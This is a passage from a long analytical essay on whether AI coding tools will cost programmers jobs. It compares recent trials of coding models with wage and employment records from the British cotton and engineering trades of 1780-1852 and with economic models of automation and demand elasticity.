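Enthusiasts can misuse the point about dates by dismissing every unwelcome trial because a better model has come out since. A US export-control directive allowed a partial check of this argument when it cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

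With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to +4.3). But this measure could hardly have shown a large gain, because users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the requests themselves. Hua also studied six ordinary model upgrades using the number of pull requests merged per week, which had more room to rise. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

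So a single new model probably doesn't overturn earlier results within a week or two. The change from autocomplete to agents was much larger. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and found that they saved changes to their code 40% more often after adopting autocomplete, and 180% more often once they had autonomous agents. The developers chose their own tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, it suggests that the kind of tool a trial tested matters more than whether it used the latest model.

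### Why a faster task doesn't settle the number of jobs

If an employer could get Copilot's 2022 result on all its work, with each task taking 71 minutes instead of 161, it could do the same work with 44% of its programmers, or keep them all and produce 2.3 times as much software. Peng's trial didn't measure the demand for software, so it can't show which the employer would choose. A slowdown wouldn't make jobs safe either. In 2025 the economists, the machine-learning experts and the developers all believed that AI saved time, and an employer who shared that belief could have cut staff.

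Completing a coding task is also only one step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrank sharply between writing code and releasing it, because people still had to do other parts of the work.

Most of these trials compared programmers with other programmers or with themselves, so they can't measure how much work programmers could lose to people who have never written code. Bennett's trial may come closer than the others, because those assigned to use AI include 2,556 people from areas such as sales and marketing, most of whom can't program. They received the same tasks as the developers. If they score nearly as well, employers will have a reason to give them some of the developers' work.

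## Wages and jobs in the cotton industry, 1780 to 1835

Unlike the trials of AI tools, the records of the British cotton industry cover pay and jobs over the decades when machines spread through a whole trade. Arguments (c) and (d), about the weavers who lost their living and the later generations who grew richer, depend on these records. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) brings together most of the surviving figures.

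### Cheap yarn made the weavers prosperous

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn on a wheel took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780. Larger mules halved that by about 1790. Mules powered by water or steam cut it to 300 hours around 1795, so an hour's work in a mill produced about 170 times as much yarn as an hour at a wheel.

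People still had to weave all this yarn by hand. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and many of the newcomers had been spinners. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, some weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7% or 8% by 1811–13.

*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) compares the earnings of weavers and building labourers. In Manchester in 1768, a weaver earned about 70% as much as a labourer. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 a good weaver earned, on average, about a third more than a labourer.

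Weavers' pay rose because the mills produced yarn faster than the existing weavers could use it, not because their skill was rare. Acemoglu and Johnson describe weaving as a trade that people learned easily and could start at home with little money. Noah Smith's comparison of programmers with "master weavers" is therefore misleading about most weavers. Programming takes much longer to learn, so newcomers can't enter it as quickly unless AI shortens the learning.

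### What happened to the hand spinners

The usual account is that spinning machines did little lasting harm. The historians John and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote in 1919 that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after riots in 1779 because the growing trade soon gave new jobs to those who had lost theirs. Economists of the time concluded that machinery would do as little harm elsewhere.

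The economic historian Ben Schneider writes in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children. Many fitted spinning around farm work and relied on it in the months when farms had no work for them. By 1851, textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in the jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

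Weaving could have absorbed only some of the spinners. By Allen's count, there were about 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if former spinners had taken all of the roughly 200,000 new jobs, more than two-thirds of the 700,000 would have needed other work.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The writer Arthur Young toured England in about 1770 and recorded what work people did. In 1834, a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about work for women. In the places covered by both, Young had found work available everywhere and spinning in over 40%. By 1834, none reported spinning. Half reported little or irregular work for women, and over a fifth said that work was seasonal. Of all 1,563 parishes that replied to the commission, 14% had no work for women.

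These replies can't show how much of the change spinning machines caused, because farming also changed in those sixty years. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, which makes it a likely cause. A survey of the poor in 1797 found only a few places where work was scarce or seasonal, perhaps because wool and flax spinning moved into factories later than cotton.

The Hammonds and Schneider may both be partly right. A cotton spinner in Lancashire could take up the new weaving work nearby, but a wool spinner in Suffolk would have had to move across the country to do so. Schneider thinks historians overlooked spinners in places like Suffolk partly because women's work left few records and partly because some scholars assumed the women had stopped working by choice. A similar mistake is possible with AI, because freelancers and people who test software or build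 simple websites could lose work without much change in the number of employed programmers.

### Weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers grew

The power loom began to spread after 1810. The table gives weekly pay in old pence (d), with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound. Factory workers include spinners and power-loom weavers.

| | 1788 | 1806 | 1813 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
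| Handloom weavers | 108,000 | 184,000 | 212,000 | 240,000 | About 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | | 240d | | 99d | 75d (1830) |
| Factory workers | 60,000 | 90,000 | 107,000 | 126,000 | |
| Their weekly pay | | 121d | | 124d | |
| Power looms | | Very few | 2,400 | 14,150 | At least 100,000 (1833) |

Between 1806 and 1820, the number of handloom weavers rose by 30% and their average weekly pay fell by 59%. In 1806, 184,000 weavers earned a total of about £184,000 a week, and in 1820, 240,000 weavers earned about £99,000. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly pay would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

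The number of weavers did not begin to fall until the 1830s, more than ten years after their pay had collapsed, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. Their numbers alone would have made the trade seem to be thriving, and counting developers could likewise miss a fall in their pay.

The figures are rough. Acemoglu and Johnson take their pay series from George Wood's 1910 work. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so income varied widely between weavers. Weavers also worked longer as rates fell, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day by the 1830s, so weekly pay understates the fall in hourly earnings. Many witnesses before Parliament wanted its help and had a reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found similar reports from observers with no sympathy for the weavers. The early headcounts are less reliable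 than the later ones. Allen gives 95,000 weavers for 1792, fewer than Acemoglu and Johnson give for 1788, although the trade was growing fast. Both sources give 240,000 for 1820.

### How much of the fall the power loom caused

The weavers' pay began to fall before there were many power looms, which is evidence against argument (c), that the power loom ruined them. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were dropping in Bolton soon after 1800. Average pay across the whole cotton industry fell from 200d in 1806 to 150d in 1815. Factory pay was steady, so nearly all of that fall must have come from the weavers. Allen estimates that power looms wove only about 5% of cotton cloth in 1815.

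The most likely additional cause of the fall in weavers' pay is that people kept entering the trade, which was easy to learn. War and the state of foreign markets must have mattered too. The power loom had a much greater effect after 1820, when it kept improving and its share of cotton cloth rose to 95% by about 1845. It is therefore a better explanation for why weavers' pay never recovered than for why it first fell.

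The first profitable power looms were slower than a good handloom weaver. Averaged over a working day, a good weaver passed the shuttle across the loom about 65 times a minute. On William Horrocks's loom of 1802, the rate was about 35. It could still compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women for less than handloom weavers earned. A new machine that stiffened the yarn before weaving also let one worker and an assistant run two looms. An employer may therefore replace skilled workers with a machine that performs worse than they do, if it is cheap enough and runs for long enough.

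Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped to bring about the power loom. He estimated the cost of making a standard piece of cloth by hand and by power loom at the prices of 1800 to 1817. At the weavers' actual pay, a power loom needed to reach about 33 passes a minute to break even, which Horrocks's loom just managed. If weavers had still earned only 70% of a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute. Inventors didn't reach that speed until shortly before 1822, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for so many years of development with nothing to sell.

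The result depends on cost estimates, some of which historians have disputed. One historian calculated that hand weaving could still compete in the mid-1830s, partly because he assumed one loom per factory worker instead of two. But the Irish linen industry supports Allen's argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Irish manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s because their labour was so cheap. They began to buy power looms after the Famine, when deaths and emigration had raised wages. High pay may similarly have made programming an attractive target for AI companies, though programming is also unusually suitable for automation because a computer can check whether code runs.

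### Why the weavers stayed

The historian David Landes attributed the slow decline in the number of handloom weavers to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not trade independence for better-paid factory discipline. Independence did matter to them. A weaver at home could choose when to work, and the whole family worked around the loom and ate together. A factory worker had to keep the owner's hours in a dangerous and unhealthy building, and factory owners often agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local mill.

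But most weavers had no other jobs to move to. In 1820, power-loom factories employed about 11,000 people, while there were 240,000 handloom weavers. The whole factory workforce, including spinners, had grown by only 36,000 since 1806. Factories also preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Lancashire, where most of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry.

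Until 1815, handloom weavers earned more than factory workers, so a weaver who moved to a mill would have taken a pay cut. By the time mills paid better, there were far fewer mill jobs than weavers who needed them. To leave in time, a weaver would have had to go while handloom weaving still looked like the better choice.

Old trades don't always decline like this. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) presents research on English bootmaking, which lost 152,000 artisan jobs and gained 144,000 new ones as it mechanised later in the century. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs. The old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. In software, the same pattern would mean fewer jobs for young developers.

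### Forty years of nearly flat wages

Argument (d) depends on whether other workers gained enough from the cotton industry, and soon enough, to set against the weavers' loss. The evidence for a rapid gain is poor. Cotton factory workers' pay hardly changed between 1806 and 1820, and fell by about 10% after allowing for prices. Their pay rose little before about 1850. Coal miners earned the same number of shillings in 1822 as in 1800, while farm wages roughly kept up with prices.

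Economic historians have argued for decades about average real wages in the country as a whole. They calculate a real wage by dividing pay by a price index, which is the cost of a typical basket of goods relative to its cost in a base year. The result depends on whose pay they count, what they put in the basket and which price records they trust. Charles Feinstein's index, published in 1998, implies that real wages grew very slowly. Gregory Clark's later index implies faster growth. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of both into a third index, which was much closer to Feinstein's.

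Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index but also report what the others imply. The yearly rates in the table follow from their totals.

| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1770–1833 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Farm wages by county, Allen's prices | 8% | 0.1% |
| The same wages, Clark's prices | 13% | 0.2% |
| Feinstein's national wage series | 21% | 0.3% |
| Clark's national wage series | 40% | 0.5% |

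The highest estimate, 0.5% a year, is five times the lowest, but even that growth would be hard for a worker to notice, since it raises pay by about a fifth over forty years. In this comparison, the choice of wage data makes more difference than the choice between Allen's and Clark's prices, although much of the debate has been about prices.

Both sides agree that real wages were slow to rise. Clark's figures show little growth until well into the 1810s, and Allen's and Feinstein's show little until the mid or late 1820s. Historians widely agree that wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. A worker who started at twenty in 1790 would have been in their forties or fifties before wages clearly improved, or in their sixties on the most cautious dates. Living conditions in the cities may have kept getting worse for longer, because of diseases such as cholera and typhus.

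Economic historians also disagree about whether employers kept gains that workers might have shared. In *Engels' Pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose in the first half of the nineteenth century while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, replies that labour's share of national income changed little.

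The two findings differ more than the wage series do, partly because they measure wages differently. A mill might pay each worker the price of ten yards of cloth a day, and later the price of twelve. Measured in what the mill sells, the wage has risen by a fifth. But if cloth has become cheaper compared with bread, the worker may not be able to buy any more bread than before. Crafts found that wages measured in what employers sell grew about as fast as productivity, and he blames slow productivity growth for holding wages back.

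*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by ITIF, an American think tank that favours new technology, makes a similar case. It puts growth in output per worker at under 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, or at most 27% over the sixty years, so there was little gain for anyone to share. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that owners took everything. The paper also dismisses the phrase "Engels' pause" because of the harm that Engels's followers did, but that harm has no bearing on wages in 1820.

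If Crafts and ITIF are right, the long delay before wages rose is a weaker guide to AI's effects, because AI could raise output much faster than steam did. Wages could then rise sooner, or owners could keep a much larger gain. The cotton figures don't show which is more likely, but they do show that pay in a particular trade can't be inferred from an average, since the weavers' pay collapsed whichever price index one uses.

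Wage rates may also be the wrong measure, because most series use pay per day and historians have to guess how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?* instead uses the pay of workers hired by the year, and concludes that older estimates of income during the Industrial Revolution are too low. Some of the higher income may have come from working more days rather than from higher daily pay.

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (Financial Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor questions whether these series help predict what AI will do to pay. Workers then had no legal trade unions or welfare state, and most couldn't vote, so she sees little reason to expect wages to respond the same way now. That seems right for the length of the delay, but these differences matter less for the weavers' basic difficulty, which was that too many people were selling the same work. A union or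 unemployment pay might have softened the fall in their income, but neither would have created 200,000 other jobs in Lancashire.

### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites, whose name now describes almost anyone who dislikes a new technology, were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly between 1811 and 1813. They acted in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who was probably imaginary. The attacks began in Nottingham during the war with Napoleon, when food was expensive and many people were out of work. On 11 March 1811, troops broke up a crowd there that was demanding more work and better wages, according to an article by Richard Conniff that Mind Matters (2019) quotes. Parliament then made machine-breaking punishable by death.

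Their complaints differed from place to place. The Nottingham workers knitted stockings on frames, a type of machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to employers who cut rates, hired people without proper training and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. In Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears attacked machines that did the same work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked some of the first power-loom mills.

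The country still had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, so the Luddites were not mainly handloom weavers whom the power loom had ruined. The weavers of east Lancashire rose against the machines in April 1826, when there were many more. By then, as the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes, many weavers had sold nearly all their household goods and were working 16 hours a day for next to nothing.

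None of these people thought the machines would fail. Luddites broke shearing frames because the frames worked, so they are a poor example for argument (a), in which experts underestimate a new tool.

### The mechanics who built the machines

The software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, thinks programmers who object to AI are more like the smiths and mechanics who built the looms than the Luddites, with whom many of them identify. Programmers have spent their careers automating other people's work, including that of typing pools, travel agencies and typesetting firms, so he thinks it is undignified for them to object when their own work is automated. He adds that machines later took the mechanics' work too, in "almost an exact parallel", and that the mechanics' protest failed in 1852.

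In *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*, the historian Keith Burgess describes the early machine-builders, called millwrights, as men who could design a machine, make its parts with a chisel and file, and install it. In London they refused to work for less than seven shillings a day. The number of power looms rose from 14,150 in 1820 to about 225,000 in the mid-1840s, while railways needed thousands of locomotives. There were too few skilled men to build these machines, and their wages rose.

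Employers responded by buying machine tools, which cut and shape metal largely by themselves. Over about thirty years, the cost of flattening a square foot of cast iron fell from 12 shillings to one penny. By 1841, a labourer earning 12 to 14 shillings a week, about a third of a millwright's pay, could run the machine that did this work. The engineer James Nasmyth said he had gone from employing four mechanics for every boy to employing nearly four boys for every mechanic. As with the weavers, a boom made the skilled workers expensive just before machines made employers less dependent on them.

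Goedecke's account of the dispute itself is less accurate. The table compares it with Burgess's in *Trade Union Policy and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*.

| Goedecke | Burgess |
|---|---|
| It came fifty years after the Luddites | It came about forty years after them |
| The engineers were on strike | Union members refused overtime, and employers locked them out |
| Unskilled "illegal men" were taking over the machines | True at advanced firms, but the union's leaders refused to demand their dismissal and campaigned against overtime and piecework |
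| The men went back after four months, when the money ran out | Roughly right: the lockout lasted from 10 January to late April, and the union spent £63,000 in half a year while taking in £44,000 |
| It failed partly because people saw the engineers as hypocrites | It failed because of the cost, the replacement workers and public support for employers' property rights |

Workers at Hibbert and Platt in Oldham, the largest maker of textile machinery, demanded that the firm dismiss the "illegal men", who had not served an apprenticeship. These workers were the closest equivalent to Goedecke's loom-builders. The firm agreed in May 1851, but other employers formed an association to resist the demand. They told the public that it was the policy of the whole union, and The Times believed them. Historians still disagree about how much the demand mattered. *The Origins of the 1852 Lock-Out in the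 British Engineering Industry Reconsidered* (1978), which Goedecke links to, calls the dispute "a bone of contention".

Goedecke's evidence for the engineers' hypocrisy is a sentence from The Times comparing their complaint to "the cry of the handloom weavers" against irresistible laws. But The Times was accusing the engineers of fighting economics, not of having done to the weavers what they were now complaining about.

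The union's membership rules probably did it more harm. The lockout put about 10,000 unapprenticed workers out of work, along with at most 3,500 union members and 1,500 other skilled men. To win, the union needed to support all of them so that none would go back, but it had never admitted the unapprenticed as members and couldn't afford to pay them. Employers such as Nasmyth promoted labourers into the vacant jobs and bought more machines. The men returned after signing a promise to have nothing to do with any union that interfered with how their employer ran the business.

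Goedecke's main point is that someone who automated other people's jobs for twenty years is in a weak position to call automation unjust now. This doesn't depend on the details about 1852. But it doesn't help forecast what will happen to programmers, since the weavers hadn't automated anyone's job and that didn't protect them.

For forecasting AI's effect on programmers, the mechanics are arguably a closer comparison than the weavers. Their work required long training and judgement, and they made the machines that other industries used. Their trade survived mechanisation, unlike handloom weaving. Joseph Whitworth's engineering firm grew from 172 men in 1844 to 636 in 1854, and the Leeds locomotive maker Kitson grew from 259 to 431 between 1845 and 1851. But the all-round craftsmen lost control over who could do the work and on what terms.

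This hurt the skilled men less in a boom, when there was enough work for both them and the cheaper newcomers. In the slump of 1849, about one in seven members of the main engineering union was out of work, but by 1851 under 3% were. Small firms that couldn't afford machine tools also kept hiring men with the old skills. At Hibbert and Platt, some skilled men did well by contracting for jobs, setting up the machines and leaving labourers to mind them, though their fellow workers accused them of ruining the trade.

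## Why mechanisation raised the demand for some workers and destroyed it for others

Spinning machines raised the demand for handloom weavers, and the power loom later destroyed it. Both machines saved labour in the cotton industry, and they arrived within about forty years of each other. To use the cotton trade as a guide to programming, we need to know why they had opposite effects on the weavers.

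### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew the claim in a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter begins by explaining why he had believed it. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Some of the stocking makers lose their jobs, but their employer still has the money that used to pay them. Ricardo had assumed he would use it to hire people to make something else.

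He now described an employer who no longer had that money because he had spent it on building a machine. The employer's workers normally produce food and other necessities, but for one year he has half of them build the machine instead.

| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built |
|---|---|---|
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Value of the new machine | | £7,500 |
| Employer's profit, which he consumes | £2,000 | £2,000 |
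| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |

The employer is as rich as before. With the machine, a smaller workforce can produce £7,500 worth of goods a year, which covers their wages and his usual £2,000 profit. But the money for wages has fallen by 58%. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

The example assumes that wages come out of last year's produce, but a modern company can borrow to pay them. Ricardo admitted that he had made the machine arrive suddenly to keep the example simple. Real machines spread gradually, and he expected employers to save part of their gains and eventually hire more people. He still opposed discouraging machinery because he thought that would send capital abroad.

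Acemoglu and Johnson think the power loom changed Ricardo's mind. He had heard a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817 and rejected it. Then he entered Parliament, where he sat on a committee on poor relief while the weavers were protesting about their pay. Their inference is reasonable, though nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that confirms it. In a letter of June 1821, he also wrote that if machines could do all the work that people did, there would be "no demand for labor".

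### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists now usually analyse the problem by dividing work into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, imagine all the tasks in an industry arranged in a line, with those that suit machines at one end and those that suit people at the other. Automation moves the boundary towards the human end. New tasks that people do better than machines lengthen the line at that end. In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of the industry's income equals the share of tasks they do.

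Employers' total wage bill is the value of output multiplied by the share of tasks that people do. Suppose an industry produces £100 million a year and people do 60% of the tasks, so workers receive £60 million. Machines then take over some tasks and the human share falls to 50%. If output stays the same, workers lose £10 million, and this loss is the displacement effect. But production is now cheaper, so output grows, and the industry needs more of the work that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Workers as a group earn more than before only if output rises above £120 million.

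A machine that is barely better than human workers can therefore harm them more than one that is much better. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but save very little money, such as automated customer service. The first power looms seem to fit too, since on Allen's estimates they barely matched the cost of weaving by hand. In programming, the equivalent would be an agent that costs nearly as much as the junior developer it replaces. The developer would lose the job, and the price of software would barely fall, so customers would have little reason to order more.

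The model explains fairly well why demand for hand weavers rose and then fell. Spinning machines made yarn much cheaper, and people still had to weave it by hand, so the productivity effect raised demand for weavers. When the power loom arrived, machines already did most of the spinning, so cheaper weaving created few jobs in spinning. Clothing was also a small part of what most families spent, so cheaper cloth left them little extra money for other goods. Acemoglu and Johnson add that new tasks were not widespread until after about 1850, although the railways began to create some in the 1830s.

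Hand spinners are a difficult case for the model. Many lost their work, and the new jobs in weaving were often in another part of the country. Total demand for labour can rise without helping the people whose tasks were mechanised.

Workers as a group fared better when American farming was mechanised. As horse-drawn reapers spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But industry was growing, and it paid out a larger part of its income in wages than farming did. It also created new kinds of work, which helped raise labour's share of industrial income from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the whole American private sector since the Second World War.

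| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total pay per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |

(Smaller effects make up the difference between the first three rows and the last.) New tasks almost exactly replaced the lost ones in the first period but made up for only half of them in the second. These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo counted as displacement any fall in labour's share of an industry's income that wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain. Anything else that lowered the share, such as weaker competition between companies, would look like automation in their figures.

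A fall in labour's share of income doesn't necessarily mean a fall in pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut workers' share of it. The estimate is for average wages, so even if it is right, pay in a particular trade could have fallen.

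Programming is one of the new tasks on Acemoglu and Restrepo's list. Computers took over much clerical work, but they also created a need for people to write software. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, find that technology consistently raised demand for better-educated and better-paid occupations during the twentieth century. Programmers have benefited from automation for as long as their occupation has existed, which may be one reason many expect to keep benefiting.

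### Why cotton, steel and cars gained jobs and then lost them

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses it to explain why three American industries added production workers for decades as they mechanised, then shed them as they mechanised further.

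During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought about a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed roughly three times as many workers. The later decline was just as dramatic. Mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen estimates that elasticity fell from well above one to almost nothing in all three industries:

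| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Clothing shows why mechanisation had both effects. Bessen points out in *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing. When cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so a further fall in price only slightly increased sales of cloth, for things like curtains.

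Suppose output per worker rises by 1% and competition lowers the price by 1%. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, purchases rise by 2% and the industry needs about 1% more workers. If the elasticity is 0.5, purchases rise by only 0.5% and the industry needs about 0.5% fewer. Employment therefore grows when the elasticity is above one and shrinks when it is below one, and faster progress only speeds up the change. Bessen notes that output per worker in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, which is a good argument against predicting job losses from the speed of AI progress alone.

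Bessen calls his elasticities "very rough", and the model leaves out foreign trade, which eliminated many textile jobs after 1995. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of worker within an industry. A weaver at a handloom and a girl minding two power looms both count as textile workers, so employment in the industry could grow while power-loom workers replaced handloom weavers. Optimists often repeat Bessen's finding that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. This statistic has the same problem, since it would count weaving as having survived the power loom because the people who ran the looms were still weavers.

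### A worked example for software

Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the labour in a piece of software, and that AI cuts the coding labour by 80% and leaves the rest unchanged. Each piece of software then needs 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68 times as much labour as before. If the price falls in the same proportion, the number of units sold is multiplied by 0.68 to the power of minus the price elasticity of demand. Employment is labour per unit times units sold, so it is multiplied by 0.68 to the power of (1 − elasticity).

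| Elasticity | Software sold | Total employment | Hours spent writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 0.43 |

All figures are multiples of the level before AI. The same tool cuts jobs by 18% at the lowest elasticity and increases them by 47% at the highest. But the last column shows that at an elasticity of 2, hours spent writing code still fall by more than half, and all the growth is in the other work. Coding hours would hold steady only if people bought five times as much software, which takes an elasticity of about 4.2. Somebody whose only skill is writing code could share the weavers' experience even during a boom in software jobs.

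The example rests on several assumptions:

- The price falls as much as the labour does. This requires strong competition, unchanged wages and AI that costs next to nothing. If the price fell only half as far, to 0.84, employment at an elasticity of 2 would be 0.96 instead of 1.47.
- The elasticity stays the same all the way down. Bessen's figures suggest that it falls as people get what they want.
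- The other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Checking AI's code could make it longer.
- Customers buy software instead of using AI to make their own.
- Nothing else changes, including customers' incomes and the quality of the software.

Nobody in this debate has a good estimate of how elastic demand for software is. Narayanan and Kapoor call it highly price elastic without giving a number. O'Reilly's tenfold and twentyfold figures imply an elasticity of about 1.3 if prices fall in step. The growth of software since 1950 doesn't settle the question, because computers also got cheaper and far more people came to own one. The elasticity probably differs between markets. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that developers used AI to publish more mobile apps, but app use did not rise. Apps compete for people's limited time, whereas a company may have hundreds of procedures it would automate if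 software were cheap enough.

Software engineers can lose jobs even if AI leaves some bottlenecks in producing software and demand has no ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand has no ceiling and people still do most of the work, yet employment falls by 18%. Optimists sometimes assume that job losses require more than this. The blogger dr0l3, for example, argues in *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* that AI can displace engineers only if it clears every bottleneck and demand also has a ceiling.

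If AI clears every bottleneck, producing software will require no labour, and employment will be zero however much software people buy. Ricardo made the same general point in 1821. Bessen accepts it, which is partly why he limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years.

The approach to zero can be misleading. Suppose that, once AI is in use, computing adds 5% of the original price to the cost of each piece of software, and that the elasticity is always 2.

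| Labour per unit | Price | Software sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (before AI) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 278 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 400 | 0 |

Employment rises fivefold before it disappears. An elasticity of 2 is high for such a large fall in price, so the increase would probably be smaller. Still, a rise in programming jobs would be weak evidence that full automation is far away.

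### Deciding, executing and delivering

Whether AI can cut labour per unit from 0.68 to zero depends on the work outside coding. A bottleneck task is one that nobody has automated, so it limits how much the automated tasks can speed up the whole. In the example, even instant and perfect coding would reduce labour per unit only to 0.60.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has compressed execution, but that the other two will remain bottlenecks because someone must still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. Both jobs require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers. As evidence they cite Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, in which agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of the bottlenecks a little,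 since AI can write eight lines where a person would write three, and a release can contain more than it used to.

They expect deciding to remain human work even as AI gets better at it. Once AI can make a particular decision, every competitor can get it made just as cheaply, so companies will compete on the decisions that still need people. They expect delivering to remain human work too, partly because society can legally require a person to be accountable for software, whatever AI can do. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

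Bottlenecks can also make the remaining work more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which a weak result in one task spoils the rest, as one faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose an engineer splits the day equally between coding and design and does each to a quality of 0.5. The product's value is the two qualities multiplied together, or 0.25. If AI takes over the coding at the same quality, the engineer can spend all day on design and reach 1.0, which doubles the product's value to 0.5. Estimates that add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do miss this gain. Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise as a result, though it doesn't have to.

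Pay and employment may move in opposite directions. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, discusses work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how a job changes depending on which tasks a machine removes. A job that loses its easy tasks becomes more specialised, and fewer people can do it. If the machine removes the hard tasks instead, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while wages fall. The number of handloom weavers grew as their pay collapsed, though their trade had been easy to enter from the start.

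The three-part division is convincing for 2026, but less so for later years. Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits on AI's capabilities are not what has protected deciding and delivering. Yet their main reason for checking every change is that today's AI is too unreliable to trust, which is such a limit. If agents made fewer mistakes than human reviewers, much of the checking would become unnecessary. The law could still require an accountable person without requiring as many people as before, just as a crane needs an operator but replaced many people who carried bricks.

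### When agents decide and deliver as well

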